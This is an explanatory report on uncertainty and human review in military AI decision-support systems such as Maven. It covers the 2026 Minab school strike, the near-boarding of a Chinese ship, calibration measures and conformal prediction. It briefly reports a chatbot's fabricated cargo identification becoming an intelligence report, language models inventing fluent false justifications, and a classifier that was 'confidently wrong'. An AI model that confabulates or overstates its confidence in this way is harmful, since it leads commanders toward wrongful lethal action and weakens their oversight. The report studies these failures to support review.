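# Operational discipline and structured review when AI is uncertain in defence decision support

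## What defence decision support systems do and how they are uncertain

A decision support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, track friendly and enemy units, propose targets, match weapons to them and draft plans. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1970s, when the software relied on elaborate decision trees. Rule-based software like this always gives the same output for the same input, and an officer can check the result, as when it calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Machine learning replaces the written rules with patterns that the software extracts from examples. A machine-learning system labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data, so its answer is a matter of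 degree. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says such systems are also more prone to fail in ways that testing cannot anticipate.

Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that the long debate over such weapons has drawn attention away from the software that shapes decisions earlier on. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, also point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover decision support. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang distrust the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps. A list of ten candidate targets, for example,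 leaves out everything else before an officer sees it.

### One output, from sensor to assessment

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional case through such software. Advanced militaries already use the technology it describes. In the story, an army uses satellite images and mobile phone signals to watch a town from which its enemy has launched attacks. An algorithm that looks for changes in the images flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre, and the army begins tracking every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text message in a dialect the analyst cannot read. Software produces a translation containing the words "launching soon", and the duty translator is unavailable.

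The system then fuses the new sensor data with records already on file. It matches the phone's SIM card to a telecoms registration and finds the name of a 30-year-old man. It combines his call logs, social media contacts and camera sightings into a score of seven out of ten, which is the cut-off for classifying someone as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Command signs off and sends a drone, whose software classifies four people loading crates as military-aged males. The recommendation is to strike before the trucks leave.

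Military doctrine requires two checks before a recommendation like this leads to an attack. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence about a proposed target is accurate. Target validation checks whether striking a vetted target is lawful and serves the commander's objectives. After a strike, analysts assess what it hit and file their assessment as data for later decisions. An analyst can vet the score of seven only by going back through its provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. The analyst would need to check the original text message as well as the translation, and the date of the SIM registration as well as the name, which is not possible in three minutes. Short deadlines also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs.

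Errors accumulate along the chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector identifies the object correctly 95 percent of the time. When it does, the match to a person or unit is right 90 percent of the time, and when both are right, the record behind the match is still current 90 percent of the time. All three are then correct in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77 percent, of cases. A screen that displays "95%" covers only the detection step. The ICRC gives an example of the output that developers are working towards, an 85 percent confidence prediction that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, with long-range artillery as the best response. This combines a classification, an allegiance, a judgment of danger and a recommendation, and the reader cannot tell which of them the 85 percent covers. The ICRC warns that when software merges steps that people used to take separately,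 the human role can shrink to approving or rejecting the result.

Software can also correctly detect a vehicle but cannot determine whether the people inside are fighters. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, American detection software identified a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died; the third lost an arm and said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

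### The main kinds of system

Most military products combine several components. Image detection models find and label objects in satellite pictures or drone video. Data fusion software merges radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts into one picture of an area. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example of target ranking, analysts receive an ordered list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians nearby. When the chosen target prepares to move, the system recalculates using only the aircraft already on station, and warns that the one available munition has a larger blast radius.

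Large language models, which generate text from patterns in large collections of writing, summarise reports, answer questions and draft briefings or plans. They can state falsehoods fluently and invent reasons for them. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such invented explanations led users to accept more wrong recommendations. When AI writes the drafts, staff also have to spend their time checking rather than writing. In a US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and someone had to identify them.

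### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System, the US military's Palantir-built platform for combining intelligence and supporting targeting, puts all of these functions in one interface. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the workflow. A detected object appears in a yellow box on a live feed. The user can validate the label, select the object as a target, compare the available strike aircraft by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports a public demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron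 Stanley, created a detection with three mouse clicks and then moved it into a workflow for action. Stanley said the same work used to involve eight or nine separate systems.

The platform also has language-model tools for querying documents and proposing courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude powered them until 2026, when a contract dispute led the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, which obliges military vendors to remove Claude. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Because the model can change while the interface stays the same, reviewers may not notice the change, and they can't rely on the old model's track record to judge the new one.

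Use of Maven has spread quickly. Every US combatant command has it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and CSIS infers roughly 80,000 users from Palantir's growth claims. The best-known measure of its effect comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. In a cell of 20, each person would have 72 seconds per decision if no one checked anyone else's work.

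These figures measure speed and headcount. CSIS writes that the platform speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms have aided is classified. The system's future role is also unsettled. The DefenseScoop article *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who called a platform for sharing intelligence and a platform for command "two fundamentally different things". The official's reason was that a command platform might do the targeting itself instead of handing candidates to people for review.

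### Where the uncertainty comes from

Commanders want AI to help them learn more about the battlefield, but relying on it adds a new uncertainty because the AI itself can have technical failures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a core dilemma. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

Noise is error in the measurements. Units in the field with poor communications may transmit their positions wrongly, so that the map shows friendly troops where there are none. Repeated or independent measurements reduce noise. Ignorance is harder to reduce, because it comes from having too few examples to learn from. Armies hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, so developers have seen too little of it to train a model to recognise it. Probasco and colleagues judge that traditional intelligence analysis is worth more than AI in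 such cases, because an analyst can draw on a wider understanding of the context.

A model may have plenty of data and still meet conditions unlike those it was trained on, a problem engineers call distribution shift. The standard military example is an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports that the program did well until testers changed the sensor and the viewing angle. Its accuracy fell to roughly 25 percent, while its confidence score was still 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong", a remark Military Times repeated in 2026.

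Other errors arise even when every sensor and algorithm works. One cause is a stale record, a database entry whose supporting evidence is too old to rely on without a new check. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes how American forces hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 after relying on ageing target databases. The enemy may also cause errors deliberately. Russian forces in Ukraine have painted trucks with zebra stripes. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys says the stripes push the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that the vehicles no longer look like the images the classifier trained on. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, though the enemy can then paint a new pattern.

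Some questions have no knowable answer when they are asked. Probasco and colleagues compare them to tossing a fair coin. After 10,000 tosses, an observer knows the chance of heads to within about one percentage point but is no better at predicting the next toss. "What will the enemy do next?" is a similar question, and is harder in one respect because an opponent can notice a prediction and act against it. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty "aleatoric", and call uncertainty that more knowledge would remove "epistemic".

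### What the system can detect and what it cannot

Software can flag some of this uncertainty by itself. A blurred image tends to produce low scores for every label. A missing field, two sources that disagree, or an entry dated years ago can each trigger a warning, if someone has written the rule and the date is genuine. The dangerous cases give no such warning. Many image classifiers turn their raw scores into percentages that must add up to 100 over a fixed list of labels. If an image shows a striped truck and "striped truck" is not on the list, the classifier still divides the 100 percent among the listed labels, and one may score far higher than the rest. Similarly, a wrong record will pass every test for age and completeness if it was entered last week with every field filled in.

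People sometimes notice problems that the software does not detect. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne's exercises saw an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it. But the ICRC warns that deliberate attacks on a model can produce errors that operators cannot see either. It therefore makes sense to recheck an output when the system reports low confidence, but high reported confidence is a poor reason to skip the check.

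Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right; in the Air Force test the two were 65 points apart. Analytic confidence is the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not the probability of the event. An analyst could assign a 50 percent probability both to heads on a coin already tossed 10,000 times and to an ambush tomorrow reported by one untested informant, but would have excellent evidence for the first estimate and almost none for the second.

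### The review sequence

Structured review is a check with fixed steps, named reviewers, stated criteria and a written result, done before anyone acts on an output. Operational discipline means carrying out the required checks every time, including under time pressure, and recording any skipped. No published defence protocol is known to cover such a review from the first statement of confidence to the final record. Proposals from other fields cover parts of it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) requires that a reviewer can open every source the model cites and check whether it supports the claim. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) sends uncertain cases to manual review, a request for evidence, escalation or rejection. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), written for AI-produced research, reserves four decisions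 for a person and keeps superseded runs on file.

The sequence drawn from these and other fields has six steps. First, the system states its confidence and lists what is missing. Intelligence analysts already do this for their own judgments, but extending the duty to software is a proposal. Second, a rule routes the case, which is also a proposal for military use. Abstention means that the system refuses to answer or hands the case to a person because its confidence is too low. The review threshold is the level of confidence or consequence at which a case must go to a person. Third, the reviewer checks the evidence, its age and its provenance, which existing doctrine requires for targets and calls vetting. Fourth, the reviewer makes an independent judgment before the machine's answer can influence it. This is an established practice in medical imaging, where two radiologists may read the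 same scan separately. Fifth, an authorised person decides whether to strike, wait or collect more information, with validation as the doctrinal check. Going ahead despite a warning or a missing check requires a waiver, which is a recorded decision by a named person to proceed. Sixth, the unit records what the system displayed, what the reviewers checked and who decided, much as aviation keeps records for accident investigators.

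## Why uncertain output needs human review: two cases from the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first morning, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. US records still listed the school as a military site. That spring, US forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Officials stopped the operation shortly before it began. In both cases the information was wrong, and a person could have checked it by ordinary means. Satellite pictures of Minab are public, but almost everything the public knows about decisions inside the US military comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

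### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the two as a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reports that a wall was built between them in 2015 and that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, based on analysis of later pictures by the Post and outside experts. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Torpey's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. It may have kept some link to the Guard's navy, but experts cited by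 the Post say that being beside a base, or even inside one, does not make a school a legitimate target.

American records did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each site has a number and an assigned office that must keep its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office for Minab was probably either the agency itself or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the Los Angeles Times, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years late.

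In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, the pictures were recent enough to show a football pitch and a playground, and newer ones would not have solved the problem unless someone also recognised the school and changed the label.

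Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab, which relays CNN's report, adds that analysts could not update all the information before the war began. A waiver should record any decision to ignore such alerts, but The New Arab's account does not name anyone who made that decision or mention a record of it.

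Meanwhile, planners added hundreds of locations to the target list in the last weeks before the war, according to one of the Post's sources, who did not know whether the school was among them. A former senior defence official thought the school had been on a list for much longer. Others gave the Post different explanations of why it was listed. One said the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target, another knew only of an arms depot in the same area, and a third recalled "some confusion".

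The site then went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended first-day target, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg. They also said that work on the target list now took minutes instead of hours.

### The last checks before the strike

Several opportunities to catch the error remained. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual practice for a fixed target. Military lawyers examine the list, and in the last 24 to 48 hours reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The experts Albergotti consulted did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison at Minab. They added that reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it.

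Target vetting was another such check, but the Los Angeles Times report describes it as optional, so a command could approve a target without it. A former senior intelligence official told the paper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is not known whether the review included vetting. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that, given the speed and scale of the operation, older targets may not have received updated vetting. The Post could not establish who approved the target. A three-star commander usually gives approval, or someone higher if the target is sensitive.

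Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during classes, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The bombing of Iran had begun earlier that morning, and parents were already arriving to take their children home. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media gave higher figures of at least 175 in March and 182 in July. Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) put the toll above 165.

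Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, Bloomberg's sources said. President Trump still blamed Iran in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened an inquiry that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a separate intelligence review. In June, senators tried to withhold the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon submitted the inquiry's report. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes further demands in July.

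In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. By then it had been nearly finished for months. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. Crust News, relaying Bloomberg, says the report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. Outsiders cannot see the evidence for those findings until the Pentagon publishes the report.

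### The dispute over AI's part

The officials told Bloomberg that some people at Centcom relied too heavily on Maven, which is a narrower claim than saying the software was faulty. They also said some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence about a target, though it is unclear why. A user who expected this would see an unflagged target as one that had passed a check.

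This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the platform already contained alerts about old intelligence, users had some reason to expect warnings. However, The New Arab does not name the platform, and it may not have been Maven. Alerts in one program would not necessarily reach someone who worked only in another, so one group of staff could have dismissed a warning while another saw none and was reassured. This would explain both reports, but neither confirms it.

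Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. Palantir has since added functions that look for intelligence deficiencies. This suggests that such functions were technically possible earlier, but it does not prove that the company had a duty to provide them then.

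Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compile target lists. They say analysts missed small changes in the satellite pictures, and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more material than the human-led process and a simple internet search could have revealed the school. He also writes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while people choose fixed sites like Minab long in advance. The Post gives AI a larger role, reporting that Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Albergotti was writing in March, six months before Bloomberg reported the investigators' view.

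These accounts are largely compatible. People created the entry and failed to correct it. Maven could have worked as Palantir built it while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven at its start, told the Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data is "your biggest challenge". He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

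The strike might have happened without Maven. The United States had been drawing up target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and an entirely manual process could have selected the school from the same false entry. The former defence official who spoke to the Post warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved at all. But when list work takes minutes instead of hours, staff have less time to recheck a target. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra confirmation. More time still would not have guaranteed a better result, since the building had already passed through several unhurried reviews.

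### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report caused immediate alarm, but the information about the ship was false and came from an AI system. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

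The process began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst asked a chatbot to assess it, and the chatbot wrongly identified the material as part of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write an intelligence report based on that answer, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. In Torpey's summary, the chatbot's answer was that the components were going to Iran, which was at war with the United States.

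The military made plans to intercept the vessel. In the CNN account that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length, two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation. They found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation was called off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

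The misreading alone might have done little harm. An analyst who sees an answer in a chat window knows it came from a chatbot and can compare it with the manifest. But the analyst turned the answer into an intelligence report, whose readers apparently did not know that AI had helped to write it, since officials discovered this only when they investigated. Wide circulation may have made the claim seem better established, although every reader was relying on the same chatbot answer. One sentence explaining where the identification came from would have told them that nobody had yet confirmed it.

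*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and that Centcom did not immediately respond to questions. The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one, according to TechSpot. The published accounts of the incident also leave out the facts that matter most for designing a review, including what made officials look again, who they were and whether any rule required it. Without those facts, we cannot tell whether a mandatory check worked late, which would be evidence for mandatory checks, or whether the US military was lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious.

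The same conditions could produce another such report. US officials told CNN that the military had encountered other AI hallucinations, and analysts reportedly face growing pressure to issue reports faster with AI. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. Different parts of the government already use different tools under different orders and safety standards, officials said in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

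### What a person can add

A person can look for information that the system does not have. At Minab, evidence that the target record was wrong was on Google Maps, on the school's website and in the 2019 note. A reviewer could have searched for the site by name, asked for a current picture or traced the analyst who wrote the note. With the ship, officials could go back to the manifest and ask the analyst how the identification had been made. An alert about an entry's age can prompt such a search, but it cannot show what has changed at the site.

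Software can do part of this searching. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. That would probably have caught the Minab entry without an officer having to check every address by hand. The case for human review is stronger when no other database holds the answer. Someone may have to send a drone for a new look, press a source for details or decide that two conflicting reports cannot both be right. These steps use scarce resources, so a commander has to decide which other tasks will go without those resources.

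People with authority can also postpone a strike. The building in Minab had been in the same place for more than a decade and would still be there later, so a commander with doubts could have taken it off the first day's list and put it back once someone had confirmed what it was. Delay carries risks in war, and the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack before Iran could move people and equipment. That is a reason to strike quickly where the evidence is current, but it does little to justify haste over an old entry that nobody had rechecked. A program can hold a case automatically if its designers have written a rule for it, but whether the delay will damage the wider campaign is a military judgment.

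Human review also means that a person can be held responsible for the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Unlike software, a person who makes such a decision can explain it to investigators, lose a command or stand trial. The company that supplies the software may disclaim responsibility for the data, as Palantir has. An officer who must later explain an approval also has a reason to ask questions before giving it.

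Neither case shows that this incentive works. More than nine months after Minab, the Pentagon has not publicly said who approved the target. A United Nations mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime, and *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports that a lawsuit has been filed. Cooper's assurance is hard to test if nobody outside the military can learn which human made the decision and what they had seen.

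### The objection that people were already there

People took part in both cases, and at Minab they failed at almost every stage. An analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in the wrong place, others reviewed the building but did not change its label, and officials reportedly ignored the alerts. In the ship case, a human analyst turned a chatbot's mistake into an intelligence report. Defenders of military AI often promise a "human in the loop", a person who must approve an action before it happens. At least one such person approved the Minab strike, and experiments on automation bias also give reason to doubt that approval alone offers much protection.

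Albergotti extends the objection by comparing military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, though their rare crashes attract more attention. If software makes fewer errors than analysts, adding more people could make targeting worse. That is possible, but he offers no comparable figures for targeting. He also acknowledges that automation increases the number of strikes a military can carry out, so total errors could rise even if the error rate fell. For example, a force that halved its error rate but struck three times as many targets would make 50 percent more errors.

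The objection does show that a human presence is not enough. It is weaker against review itself, because people did different things in the two cases. The officials who stopped the boarding found out where the finished report's central claim had come from. The reporting on Minab does not describe anyone making a similar check in the final days, such as comparing a current picture of the site with an old one. Additional reviewers would not have caught the mistake by rereading the same database entry.

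The ship may also have received closer attention because boarding a Chinese vessel was obviously dangerous and the report concerned one unusual operation. The Minab entry falsely described a school as a routine military building, on a list of more than a thousand targets. Nothing in the record showed that children were there or that the target was sensitive, so a rule that reserves close review for targets marked as sensitive would have missed it.

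Even at that scale, analysts could probably check every fixed target afresh. As a rough guess, an analyst might need ten minutes to compare a new satellite image with an old one and look the site up on a public map. At that rate, a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, which seven analysts could finish in two days of 12-hour shifts. Difficult cases would take longer, and new images are not always available. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. A final check of the fixed sites would add little to that work, provided that it starts before the first day and that someone has the authority to remove a target.

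Trained people may be harder to find than time for review. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A member of a civilian-harm team might have noticed the school, but after deep staff cuts nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

Two incidents cannot show how often human review succeeds. Reporters hear about missiles destroying a school or a boarding party turning back at the last moment. They rarely hear about an analyst making a routine correction, and they cannot report an error that nobody has noticed. Review can also do harm by delaying justified action. If the cargo had really been nuclear components, a long check might have let the ship reach port. To judge whether review does more good than harm, the military would also need to count the sound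 reports and lawful targets that its reviewers wrongly delayed or rejected. The reporting on Minab and the ship gives no such count.

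## Getting the system to state how sure it is

A reviewer who reads "enemy launcher, 90 percent" needs to know how often such labels are right. The only way to find out is to compare the system's past confidence figures with what was there. Weather forecasters have scored their forecasts this way for decades. This kind of scoring is still a proposal for targeting software, and no armed force appears to have published such a comparison for a system in use.

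### Measuring calibration

Suppose a detector labels 200 objects as launchers, each with 90 percent confidence, and later checks show that 150 of them were launchers. The detector was right 75 percent of the time, so it was overconfident by 15 percentage points.

The Brier score puts a figure on the error. For each detection, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the label was right, 0 if it was wrong), square the result, and average over all N detections:

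Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

With the detector's stated confidence of 90 percent, each of the 150 correct labels adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the 50 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 42, and dividing by 200 gives a score of 0.21. If the detector had stated 75 percent, which matches its accuracy, the correct labels would have added 0.0625 each and the wrong ones 0.5625, for a score of 0.1875. Lower scores are better, and 75 percent gives the lowest score of any single figure on these 200 cases. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

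A calibrated 75 percent on every object still leaves 50 wrong labels, with no way to tell which they are. A better detector might give 95 percent to half of the objects and be right about 95 of those 100, and give 55 percent to the rest and be right about 55. It would make the same number of errors, but its Brier score would fall to 0.1475 and a reviewer would know which labels to check first. This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, while the other common measure captures only calibration.

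That other measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The 200 detections fall into one bin, so the error is 0.15. If the same detector also labelled 100 objects 60 percent and was right about 60 of them, the overall error would drop to 0.10, although the 90 percent label would be as misleading as before. For uses where a single large error matters, the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests reporting the worst bin, which here is still 0.15. Bins can also hide errors completely. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 81 percent confidence and 89 of them are right, and another 100 with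 89 percent confidence and 81 of them are right. In a bin running from 80 to 90 percent, average confidence and accuracy are both 85 percent, so the measured error is zero. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work showing that the measure tends to understate miscalibration because of such binning.

All of this requires cases where someone has established the true answer. With 150 right out of 200, the usual 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 69 to 80 percent, which rules out 90 percent. With 15 right out of 20, it runs from about 53 to 89 percent, and the unit can conclude little more than "probably overconfident". A unit may never get 200 verified examples of rare equipment. Units also tend to learn the truth about targets they strike or revisit, but seldom about those they dismiss, so even a long record can be lopsided.

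### What image classifiers can report

The easiest figure to get is the classifier's own percentage for each label, but the way it is calculated does not ensure that it matches the rate of correct answers. Researchers in the late 2010s found that neural networks were usually overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer ones were usually underconfident. On a standard collection of web photographs, the newer network ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, mostly because its scores were too low. An older network was right 81.8 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.038.

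Engineers can correct this after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen on a set of labelled examples, before turning them into percentages. This changes the percentages but not the top label, and it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. Hekler and colleagues then blurred the photographs and degraded them in other ways, at five levels of severity. The corrections helped less as the damage grew, and at the two worst levels every method they tried left one of the newer networks worse calibrated than it was with no correction. A unit that tunes its detector on clear desert images and then operates in smoke could make its calibration worse in the same way. Results on web photographs also don't transfer reliably to other kinds of images. On four sets of medical images, an older style of network design was consistently better calibrated,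 so a military buyer would have to test on its own radar and infrared pictures.

Developers can also use an ensemble, in which they train several networks on the same task and average their answers. Disagreement between the networks suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. But networks trained on the same pictures have the same gaps. If none was trained on pictures of inflatable decoys, all of them may classify one as a tank. Averaging does not guarantee calibration either. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) cites tests on 25 two-way classification tasks in which ensembles of small networks were often poorly calibrated, as were the single networks.

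Out-of-distribution detection uses a separate program to check whether an image resembles the training data at all. It would be the natural defence against the zebra-striped trucks in Ukraine. Many of these programs measure how far the network's internal description of a new image lies from its descriptions of the training images, or how unsure the network's prediction is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither measurement establishes whether the image is of a new kind. For example, a network trained to tell tanks from lorries may learn only the features that separate them, such as tracks, turrets and wheels. A school bus has wheels and no turret, so its internal description may be close to those of lorries, and the program will not flag it. Better tuning cannot remove such errors, because the network never learned the features that would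 distinguish the new object.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label and its percentage with a set of labels, such as "launcher or fuel lorry", and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. In the most common version, an engineer takes, say, 999 labelled images that the network did not train on. For each image, the engineer calculates how badly the correct label fits, for instance as one minus the score the network gave that label. The engineer then uses the 900th smallest of these misfit values as a cut-off. For a new image, the program keeps every label whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off.

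The set will then contain the correct label at least 90 percent of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its misfit value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of falling among the first 900. This holds even if the network is bad, but a bad network produces larger sets. An operator who sees a set of six labels can tell that the system could not identify the image.

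The guarantee depends on the new image being like the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations as "all too common". The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose the calibration images show 900 lorries and 100 launchers, and the sets contain the right answer for 95 percent of the lorries but only 45 percent of the launchers. That makes 855 plus 45 correct sets, or 90 percent overall, yet the system misses more than half of the launchers, which matter most. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same warning about subgroups in general terms. If the enemy then moves launchers forward until they make up half of the vehicles, coverage falls to 70 percent even though no image has become harder to read. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*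 (2025) demonstrates this failure in medicine, where the guarantee held on familiar test images but broke when the researchers changed the mix of diagnoses.

Coverage can drop severely when conditions change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks whose data changed with the COVID-19 pandemic. Against a target of 90 percent, coverage ranged from 83.6 to 99.9 percent on data from before the change and from 12 to 100 percent on data from after it. Statistical tests detected a change in the data on every task, including those where coverage held up, so the tests could not be used to identify which predictions to distrust. A version of the method that adjusts its cut-off as it runs restored the coverage, but made the prediction sets substantially less informative. It also requires prompt feedback on whether each set was right, which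 a targeting cell often cannot provide. Collecting new calibration images under the changed conditions is a sounder remedy, but few people are free to verify several hundred vehicles in the first days of a war.

### What language models state about themselves

The obvious method with a language model is to ask it to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. The reliability of that percentage varies widely between models and tasks.

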